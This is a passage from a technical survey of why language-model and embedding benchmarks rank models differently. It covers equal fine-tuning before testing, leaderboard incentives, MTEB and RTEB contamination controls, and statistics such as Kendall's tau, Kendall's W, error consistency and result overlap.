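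They measured the effect on 56 language models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. Then they fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and fitted the formula again.

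As a check, they created such a lead on purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of each sufficiently large older model on the same kind of data and compared the copies with the originals. Finally, they gave both groups further identical training. The table shows the leads in percentage points:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
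| Practised copies over the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Practised copies over the originals, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone produced a lead like that of the newer models, and giving every model the same practice removed it. Another test suggests that leaked answers were not the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when the evaluator checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. A large lead appeared when the same questions listed the answers as options to pick from, as MMLU does. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at the multiple-choice format.

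### Train-before-test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used this correction to compare 61 language models on 24 benchmarks that come with training data. The models came from six families, and none had more than 14 billion parameters.

First they tested every model as released. Then they fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples. They trained for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates and used validation data to choose which version to keep. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small corrections to them. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Both before and after fine-tuning, they ranked the models on each benchmark and computed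 Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

After fine-tuning, the average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, where models answer factual questions without a list of options, had been an outlier, but its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

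Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the models' benchmark scores a single scale could explain. They used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This component explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% after. Among Alibaba's Qwen models alone, it explained 74% before and 93% after. Models trained with more computation tended to score higher on it. They interpret the component as a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation.

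To check whether fine-tuning itself had pushed the models into the same order, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model, as released, predicted text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and research papers. All the text dated from 2025, after the models' release. For models without instruction training, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning produced the shared order. For instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, tau was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues say this is expected, because instruction training improves benchmark scores but makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

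The method takes a lot of compute, since testing 61 models on 24 benchmarks with three learning rates requires at least 4,392 training runs. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could use fewer benchmarks, because each one predicts the others better under this method. A public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, already ranks language models this way.

### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training data, and the choice of substitute data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source.

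Their alternative needs a single labelled example. The model first trains on that example with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to learn the expected format. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the correct answers. It produces several answers to each question, and the training rewards those that match the majority. The result changed by less than 1% when Wang and Heckel picked a different first example.

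Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on test questions without the answers gives models an unfair advantage. They let models practise on half of the questions and compared their scores on the two halves, which were nearly the same. The method also made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA more similar, as ordinary fine-tuning had done.

They then compared a mathematics model from the Qwen family with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published scores, these versions led the original by 27 points on average. After every model received the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared. The versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage, so equal preparation doesn't erase every difference between models.

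### Why developers keep preparing for the test

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats this problem as a game between developers. Each model has a fixed quality. Its developer can add extra training aimed at the benchmark, at a cost that rises with the amount, and receives a reward R_r for finishing in place r. The developers are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own amount of extra training.

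Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium, if one exists, ranks the models by quality and involves no extra training at all. The argument starts at the bottom. The developer in last place gets nothing for training that doesn't improve the model's position, so it stops paying. The next developer can now stay ahead without paying and stops too, and so on up the list. Everyone is content with this only if overtaking the model directly above costs at least as much as it earns:

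c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r for every place r from the second down

Here e_r is the training needed to overtake and c is its cost. If the condition fails for even one place, there is no equilibrium, so developers always have a reason to keep adjusting. The condition fails most easily when models have nearly equal scores, as they do on benchmarks that are too easy or too hard.

Fine-tuning all models before the test means that one model needs more extra training to overtake another, because training on a task brings smaller and smaller gains. Chen and colleagues estimated this effect using five Qwen models on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Without prior fine-tuning, 18 training steps of eight examples each were enough for one model to overtake another. After 3,000 steps for every model, overtaking would take 384,668 more. The last figure comes from extending fitted curves more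 than a hundred times beyond the data, so the exact number is less reliable than the conclusion that overtaking takes far more training.

The model leaves out random error in the scores and assumes that developers know the quality of each other's models. It also assumes that quality on a given benchmark is a single number. Chen and colleagues allow this number to be a weighted sum of several abilities, with different weights for each benchmark. Two benchmarks could then both reach an equilibrium and still rank the models differently. So although the theorem explains why developers prepare for tests, it can't show whether one ranking should hold for all tasks.

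### Real specialisation or unequal preparation?

Some researchers think benchmarks disagree because models have different strengths, and they advise users to choose the model that is strongest at their own task. Zhang and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from preparing the models unequally. They point out that even benchmarks of the same skill rank models differently, that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that many users adapt a model before using it.

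The fall in reversals from 24% to 12% is good evidence for their view, since the models and benchmarks were the same before and after. But several features of the study limit how far it reaches:

- The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Many pairs are easy to rank because one model is so much larger, so a shortlist of similar models would probably show more than 12% reversals. All of the models date from before 2025 and are far smaller than today's strongest.
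- On 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the model only has to choose among given answers. Part of the agreement after fine-tuning may come from the tasks' similar form.
- Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than 20% of the models, mostly small ones, didn't improve with fine-tuning. They dropped seven more that require written answers, for reasons of cost and difficulty, and one whose original ranking ran against almost all the others. Equal practice may work less well on tasks like these.
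- Fine-tuning changes the model. If 50,000 examples teach an ability that a model lacked, its low score as released was accurate, and a user who doesn't plan to fine-tune should care about that score.

By contrast, the image networks of Ericsson and colleagues all learned from the same photographs, so their preparation was nearly equal from the start. If unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between language benchmarks, fine-tuning should bring little extra agreement between image datasets. The published scores fit this prediction, with an average Spearman correlation between rankings, across the 55 pairs of many-shot datasets, of 0.85 with a linear probe and 0.82 after fine-tuning.

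So fine-tuning doesn't automatically make rankings agree, which supports Zhang and colleagues' interpretation. But unequal preparation can hardly explain the disagreement that remains among these networks. In controlled experiments, Ericsson and Gouk also produced large reversals by changing only the image alterations used in training, which determined what information the vectors kept. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned every network on every dataset, yet ImageNet accuracy barely predicted how the better networks ranked on retinal images.

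Both causes therefore contribute, by amounts that depend on the models. For small language models with different and mostly undisclosed training data, equal fine-tuning removed about half of the reversals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete adaptation and measurement noise explain the other half, but their data can't separate these from real specialisation. A team that plans to fine-tune its model should give more weight to scores after equal fine-tuning, while a team that will use it as released should compare the models as released.

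### Frozen embeddings

Most users of embedding models are in the second group. Fine-tuning the model for each purpose would require storing a separate set of vectors each time, and companies that sell embeddings through an online service often don't let customers change the weights.

The train-before-test study included no embedding models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning them on the same data would make their rankings more consistent across tasks. Researchers could test this with open models by fine-tuning every model on the same training queries for each retrieval task, then comparing the rankings before and after. The result could well differ from task to task. On LIMIT, single-vector models still scored very low after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't remove every weakness.

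Preparation probably also affects some parts of an embedding benchmark more than others. The classifier that MTEB trains for its classification tasks gives a poorly prepared model some chance to catch up. In retrieval, a model already trained to match queries to documents keeps its full advantage. As a middle course, an evaluator can leave the vectors frozen and train the same kind of small adjustment on top of each model, using the same queries. This would show how much of the gap between models such an adjustment can close.

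### How MTEB marks trained models

MTEB reports preparation instead of correcting for it. Its maintainers ask developers which datasets they trained on, and compute a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model was trained on) / (all benchmark datasets)

A model counts as trained on a dataset if its developers used the dataset's training examples, even if they did not use its test examples. By this definition, e5-mistral-7b-instruct was trained on two of the English suite's 41 tasks, so its score, the share of tasks it was not trained on, is 95%. Chung and colleagues report that the top models on the older English leaderboard got there by training on benchmark tasks, and that lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar data.

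At first the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. Users objected that this penalized disclosure, because the leaderboard hid a strong model if its developers admitted to training on even one benchmark dataset but still showed models with undisclosed data. The maintainers dropped the strict filter and now show the information next to the scores.

If training on four of a suite's 41 tasks raises a model's score on each by ten points, its average rises by about one point, which can be enough to change the ranking near the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) gives a method for computing exactly how many of a suite's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a particular model first.

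The zero-shot score is also coarse. It treats a dataset the same whether the developer used a thousand examples or a million, and it misses artificial training data written to resemble the benchmark. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compared how much scores drop after changes to the test texts. If models had memorised the wording of datasets they trained on, their scores should drop more on those datasets. Among English datasets, the drop was half a point smaller on those the models had trained on than on those marked as unseen. This counts against simple memorisation, but the benefit of practising a task would survive a change of wording, so the models may still have had an advantage on datasets they trained on.

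### RTEB's private datasets

Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) describes the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), which combines public datasets that anyone can run with private ones that only the maintainers can use. A model that does well on the public datasets but much worse on the private ones is probably overfitted to public data. But the private datasets may simply be harder, so the model's gap needs to be compared with other models' gaps.

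Keeping test data private prevents developers from training on the test questions or adjusting a model until its score rises. It doesn't equalise preparation, because a developer can still train on large amounts of similar text, such as legal questions and court rulings. For a user who wants to search legal documents, the score should include the advantage from this training because it helps with that task.

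The method also relies on trust, because developers must hand over their models for testing, and on labour. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, the blogger stephantul notes that keeping such a leaderboard up to date takes substantial effort. One of the announcement's authors appears on Hugging Face as a member of Voyage AI, which sells embedding models. This is a good reason to ask who can see the private data, though it is not evidence of misuse. By July 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page listed 30 tasks in 22 languages, and its maintainers had temporarily removed the column of private results.

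Testing the candidates on an organisation's own unpublished documents gives the same protection as RTEB's private data, because no outside developer can have trained on those documents.

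## Measuring how well task rankings agree

Equal treatment removes some ranking reversals, and a few simple statistics describe how many remain. These statistics are easy to misread. For example, the same two tasks can give a Kendall's tau of −0.2 or 0.65, depending on which models are compared.

### From two tasks to many

For the five image networks in the first score matrix, tau is −0.2 between ImageNet and Cars, 0.6 between ImageNet and Pets, and 0.2 between Cars and Pets. The average is 0.2, which means that two of these tasks put 40% of the model pairs in opposite orders on average. With only five models, any single tau is weak evidence. If two tasks' rankings were unrelated, all 120 possible orders of the five models would be equally likely, and 14 of them would still give a tau of 0.6 or more.

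Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, so a list of taus soon becomes unwieldy. Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance, summarises all the tasks in one number. For m tasks and n models, add up each model's ranks to get its rank sum R_i. The average rank sum is R̄ = m(n + 1)/2, and

W = 12 Σ(R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

If every task gives the same ranking, the rank sums are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If each model's good and bad ranks cancel out, the rank sums are all equal and W is 0.

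| Model | ImageNet | Cars | Pets | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Supervised | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| SwAV | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| BYOL | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The average rank sum is 9 and the squared deviations add up to 38, so W is 12 × 38/(9 × 120) = 0.42.

That sounds like moderate agreement, but it is close to what unrelated rankings would give. W depends directly on the average Spearman correlation ρ̄ over all pairs of tasks:

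W = (1 + (m − 1)ρ̄)/m

Here ρ̄ is only 0.13. When rankings are unrelated, ρ̄ is 0 on average, so W averages 1/m, which is 0.33 for three tasks and 0.05 for twenty. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses W to compare rankings across prompts and datasets, and describes a W of 0 as essentially random. That is roughly right when there are many tasks, but with two tasks a W of 0 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

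The Friedman test statistic is m(n − 1)W. In the example this is 5.1, with an approximate p-value of 0.28, so the three tasks don't provide clear evidence that any of the five models is better overall. A small p-value would show only that the rankings agree more than they would by chance, which is much weaker than showing that one task can substitute for another.

### Different quantities under the same names

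Some papers use these names for other quantities. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measure disagreement between tasks as 1 − W. They call this "diversity" but also label it W, so their W is 0 when all rankings are identical. In the example, their W would be 0.58.

Their tau is the share of model pairs that two tasks rank in opposite order, so it too is lowest when rankings agree. ImageNet and Cars have a tau of 0.6 by this definition, and ImageNet and Pets have a tau of 0.6 by the ordinary one. A reader who confused the two definitions would mistake the tasks whose rankings agree least for those whose rankings agree most.

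*EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks built by language models, reports pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that a new benchmark orders the same way as a reference benchmark. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so an accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to a τ of 0.6. The study excludes pairs tied on the reference but counts ties on the new benchmark as errors.

The term "ordering consistency" can also mislead. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the average tau between the rankings at successive checkpoints of the same training runs, all scored on one task. A high value means the ranking settles early in training, but it is not evidence that another task would give the same ranking.

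### Measures for a single model

Tau and W describe a set of tasks, but someone choosing a model also needs to know which models keep their place. One measure is the variance of a model's rank. If r_ij is the rank of model i on task j and r̄_i is its average rank, then

V_i = Σ(r_ij − r̄_i)²/m

The top-k count is the number of tasks on which a model ranks k-th or better. Counting task types instead of tasks stops a type with many datasets from dominating the result.

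| Model | Average rank | Rank variance | Times first | Times in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised | 2.3 | 3.56 | 2 | 2 |
| SwAV | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| BYOL | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 4.7 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

SimCLR-v2 has the lowest variance in rank because it is consistently near the bottom, so variance is useful only alongside the average rank. Counting how often a model ranks in the top k avoids that problem, but the result depends on k: the supervised network ranks first most often, while DeepCluster-v2 is the only model in the top three on every task.

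Both measures also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Among all 14 networks that Ericsson and colleagues tested, SimCLR-v2 ranks seventh, fourth and sixth, and its rank variance rises from 0.22 to 1.56. DeepCluster-v2's ranks stay the same, so it now looks steadier than SimCLR-v2, although no score has changed.

### Text models across nine task types

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, applied measures of this kind to the multilingual MTEB leaderboard of December 2025. Of its 1,037 languages, 798 had only one dataset, which left about 230 to study. They examined English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish in detail. They included only open models that, according to the leaderboard's records, had not been trained on the datasets of the task type in question.

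For each language and task type, they proceeded as follows:

1. They grouped datasets on which the models' scores had a correlation above 0.9.
2. They drew one dataset at random from each group, three times, and also kept the full set.
3. They ranked the models on each selection with 15 schemes, made from five ways of combining scores and three ways of weighting datasets.
4. They computed the variance of each model's rank across the schemes, and separately across the selections of datasets.

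Finally, they counted the task types in which each model reached the top ten.

The grouping matters in English clustering, for example, because five of the nine datasets belong to one group and would get more than half of the weight in a plain average.

Different models led different task types. In classification, Qwen3-Embedding-8B was the most stable leader in all five languages, and it came first under every scheme in French, English, German and Spanish. In retrieval, bilingual-embedding-large was among the most stable leaders in all five languages, as was jina-embeddings-v3 in all but English. Both are much smaller than Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues attribute the retrieval result partly to their exclusion of models trained on the test datasets, so it doesn't show that these two would beat every model on the leaderboard.

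In bitext mining, bge-m3 led in all five languages. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues call this result fully robust, but in their detailed analysis, the model's rank varied substantially between schemes in German and Spanish. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked slightly lower in those languages, but its rank varied less. For French, they conclude that no model combined a high rank with low variation across both schemes and datasets.

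Few models were strong throughout. The table shows the number of task types in which two of them reached the top ten under most schemes:

| Language | Task types with data | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| French | 8 | 6–7 | 4–5 |
| German | 8 | 6–7 | 4–5 |
| Hindi | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Spanish | 7 | 6 | 3–4 |

The best classification model was thus outside the top ten in several other task types. Qwen3-Embedding-4B was about as consistent as llama-embed-nemotron-8b in English, French and Spanish. Only llama-embed-nemotron-8b stayed competitive in all five languages, but in each language it missed the top ten in at least one task type. One weighting method, which favours datasets whose removal changes the overall scores most, reduced its top-ten count in English from eight task types to five and that of Qwen3-Embedding-8B from six to two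 or three. When Gjorgjevikj and colleagues counted only first places, they found consistent behaviour in just two of the nine task types.

Some of the stability was guaranteed in advance. German, Hindi and Spanish each have only one clustering dataset, so there is nothing to combine and all 15 schemes must give the same ranking. Drawing different datasets from the same group is also a mild test, because the datasets were grouped by how similarly they rank models. In all five languages, the bitext mining datasets form one large group and one group with a single dataset, so every random draw contains that single dataset and one of several similar datasets from the large group. The stable leaders are therefore a good shortlist for data like MTEB's, but an unfamiliar kind of text could change their order.

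### How the choice of models changes agreement

Among all 14 networks of Ericsson and colleagues, tau between ImageNet and Cars is 0.65, compared with −0.2 among the five in the example. For ImageNet, Cars and Pets together, W is 0.93 instead of 0.42. The photographs and the readout are the same in both cases. The five networks happen to be the five best on Cars, and sorting the pairs by strength shows where the agreement comes from:

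| Pairs of networks | Number | Reversed between ImageNet and Cars | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both among the five best on Cars | 10 | 6 (60%) | −0.20 |
| One of those five and one of the other nine | 45 | 2 (4%) | 0.91 |
| Both among the other nine | 36 | 8 (22%) | 0.56 |
| All pairs | 91 | 16 (18%) | 0.65 |

Half of the pairs match a strong network with a weaker one. A pool that mixes tiny and huge models contains many such easy pairs, so tau can be high even if the two tasks' rankings disagree completely on the models anyone would consider using.

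Developers often validate a new language-model benchmark by showing that it ranks models like an established one, which is called benchmark agreement testing. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings from more than 40 benchmarks. For any given number of models, the benchmarks agreed less on the order of models with neighbouring ranks than on the order of models picked at random. They almost never agreed on the top three models.

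Tau also depends on how many models are compared. With only a handful of randomly selected models, tau between the same two benchmarks had a standard deviation of almost 0.25 across selections. Tau between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were included.

How well task rankings agree can also depend on the kind of model. In tests by Luo and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy predicted few-shot performance only among self-supervised models. A single correlation over all the models they tested would have hidden this.

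### Near-ties and measurement noise

Near-ties have the opposite effect and lower tau. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, derives how closely two independent suites of N tasks should agree. Suppose one model's lead over another varies from task to task with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the leads are independent and roughly normal, a suite's average puts the better model first with probability

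p = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two suites rank the pair in opposite orders with probability 2p(1 − p). With σ at 5 points, the chance of a reversal is:

| Tasks in each suite | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 27% |
| 20 | 30% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 4% | almost 0% |

With 20 tasks in each suite, all remaining disagreement comes from pairs of models that perform almost equally well. *STRABLE* proves more generally that disagreement shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows, at a rate set by the pair of models hardest to tell apart. A low tau among near-equal models is therefore weak evidence that two suites measure different things.

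*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well 12 language models predict the effects of changes in companies. The benchmark ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with a ranking based on real changes, but one model still fell from second place to fifth. The models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes all scored between −1.18 and −0.98, so small differences in score could reorder them. The correlation was also fragile, because leaving out two changes at US banks lowered it to 0.73.

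Two benchmarks can also rank models differently because of noise. Perlitz and colleagues point out that if a benchmark can't reliably separate its top three models, we shouldn't expect another benchmark to rank them in the same order. For this reason, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, excludes those with unreliable model rankings.

### What counts as high agreement

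Measured agreement also depends on which benchmark is the reference. Alpaca v2, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although researchers consider both to measure similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend using each model's average win rate over several suitable benchmarks as the reference. This gives a steadier result, but an average can hide results on the one task a user cares about, so that task is a better reference for someone with a single known use.

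Cut-offs are hard to justify. *Benchmark^2* (2026) averages the tau between a benchmark and each of the others in its field, and calls values above 0.7 high and those below 0.4 low. A tau of 0.7 still means that 15% of pairs of models are reversed, and 0.4 means 30%. A cut-off for tau also can't be reused for other measures. In the data of Perlitz and colleagues, a tau of 0.7 corresponded to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81.

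By a relative standard, a benchmark agrees with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. But if these correlations are roughly normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks pass even if agreement is poor overall. For choosing a model, the share of shortlisted pairs that the two benchmarks rank in opposite order is more useful than a relative or absolute label of agreement.

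Perlitz and colleagues also advise using at least ten models, picked at random from the whole range. Together, their recommendations cut the standard deviation of agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. Because agreement across a random pool describes models in general, they also recommend reporting agreement for smaller groups of similarly ranked models.

### A checking routine

Anyone with the score matrix can check a claim of agreement in five steps:

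1. **Use the same models for every task.** *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which compares short retrieval suites with full ones, includes only models that have results for every task from a single version of the published data. Otherwise a difference in rank may come from missing or outdated scores.
2. **Repeat the calculation among the top models.** It is best to choose them by something other than the tasks being compared, such as price or scores on other tasks. In the example, the five best networks on Cars give a tau of −0.2 between ImageNet and Cars, while the five best on ImageNet give 0. Both are far below the 0.65 for all 14.
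3. **Set aside differences within the margin of error.** If gaps under half a point count as ties, the three taus in the example change from −0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to −0.11, 0.75 and 0.11. Near-ties therefore explain little of the disagreement between ImageNet and Cars. A proper check would use each task's own margin, which is wider for small test sets. It should also report how many pairs remain (here nine, eight and nine of the ten), because a generous margin removes the hardest pairs and makes agreement look better.
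4. **Leave out parts of the data.** If the correlation drops sharply without one model or a few test items, as in *RehearsalBench*, it depends too much on them.
5. **Report the worst pair of tasks beside the mean.** Perlitz and colleagues published taus for all 21 pairs of seven benchmarks. The mean is 0.71, which corresponds to 14% of model pairs reversed. But tau between Chatbot Arena and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard is only 0.36, or 32% reversed. The lowest of 21 noisy values is probably a little too low, so it is worth recalculating with other models before concluding that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

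## Comparing models example by example

Two models with the same score on a task may fail on different examples. Suppose two models each classify 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly. If they misclassify the same 200, it hardly matters which one a user picks. If their errors don't overlap at all, the choice of model determines whether the answer is right for 400 photographs. A leaderboard would show 80% for both models in either case, so a user needs the results for each photograph to tell the cases apart.

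### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure how far two models' mistakes coincide. They call the measure error consistency and calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of instances that both models get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share you would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. If each model is 80% accurate, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

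| Shared errors | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 700 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 40 | 640 | 320 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

When models A and B are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.375 is what would result if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on 37.5% of instances and was independent of A on the rest. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove that kappa can be interpreted this way in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

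Kappa is harder to interpret when two models' accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high kappa can go. If one model is right on 95% of instances and the other on 80%, kappa cannot exceed 0.35, even if the weaker model makes every mistake the stronger one makes. A low kappa between a strong and a weak model is therefore poor evidence that they work differently.

A positive kappa doesn't prove that two models work alike, because some instances are harder for all models. Suppose two models get every instance in the easy half of a test right and 60% of the hard half, and their mistakes within the hard half are independent. Both score 80%, observed agreement is 0.76 and kappa is 0.25. Kappa is positive here only because both models make all their mistakes in the same half.

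The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 instances. They recommend at least 1,000 instances, and an accuracy of around 75% because kappa becomes unstable when a model makes very few mistakes. They also resampled an earlier comparison of 52 vision models with people, and the resampled rankings by similarity to people had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original ranking. This means that 94% of pairs kept their order, not 88% as they report. Still, no model's confidence interval was clearly separate from those of its neighbours.

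### Different models, similar mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and 16 networks trained on ImageNet named the objects in altered pictures, such as line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the images with mixed shape and texture, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person.

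The networks agreed with each other more than people did in all three experiments with altered pictures. The highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different numbers of layers. The exact value is uncertain because it comes from only 160 line drawings.

Training without labels does not seem to change much which images a model gets wrong. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that the errors of a self-supervised and a supervised model coincided as much as those of two models of the same type. Yet the supervised network tested by Ericsson and colleagues scores far below the self-supervised DeepCluster-v2 on the Cars dataset. Models that make similar mistakes on one set of images may therefore not score similarly on another.

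In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out two further weaknesses of error consistency. It counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers, and it ignores how confident they are. Their alternative, CAPA, keeps the form of kappa but redefines observed and chance agreement. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own predicted probabilities. Chance agreement is calculated by assuming that each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

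Error consistency and CAPA can differ substantially. Suppose the two models with 80% accuracy answer 1,000 questions with four options each, always with full confidence. Each gets 200 wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. Error consistency is 0.375 whichever wrong options they choose on those 100 questions. CAPA is 0.42 if they always choose the same wrong option and 0.13 if they never do.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In its most striking example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the study found no public information linking the two models.

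Shared mistakes can also distort a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from other models, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which needed no judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

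Letting several models vote avoids having to choose one, but the vote can be less accurate than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. One reason is that the models shared errors. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Another reason is that a plain vote counts the weakest model as much as the strongest. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure overstates the models' combined knowledge, because with 15 models some will pick the right option by luck.

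*Corroborative Learning* (2026) provides a more modest example. It trained pairs of models to identify relations between things named in a text. The two models in a pair disagreed on 18.53% of instances on average. Picking the right model for each instance would have added 5.52 points to the stronger model's score. This is an upper limit, since it requires knowing the correct answers.

### Overlap of retrieved results

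A search system returns a list instead of a single answer, so the natural way to compare two models is to count the documents their lists share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. Two lists of ten that share five documents have a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, calculated this for the top ten results of 19 embedding models. Three of the models had almost identical MTEB averages: 64.68 for mxbai-embed-large-v1, 64.64 for UAE-Large-V1 and 64.59 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The table compares UAE's results with those of the other two:

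| Dataset | Documents | Overlap with mxbai | Overlap with OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 3,600 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| SciFact | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| ArguAna | 8,670 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| FiQA-2018 | 57,000 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

UAE and mxbai are close to interchangeable, but UAE and OpenAI's model share fewer than two of their ten results on TREC-COVID. The MTEB averages do not show this difference. Overlap was generally lower on the two largest collections, and Caspari and colleagues suggest that in collections of millions of documents, two models might return almost entirely different results. Each figure is an average over only 25 queries, so small differences in the table mean little.

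Two models can both be right even when their results have low overlap. TREC-COVID queries have hundreds of relevant documents, so two models can return completely different lists that are both perfect. On a task with only two relevant documents per query, such as LIMIT, two perfect models must both return the same two. An evaluator with relevance labels should therefore also count how many relevant documents each model finds that the other misses.

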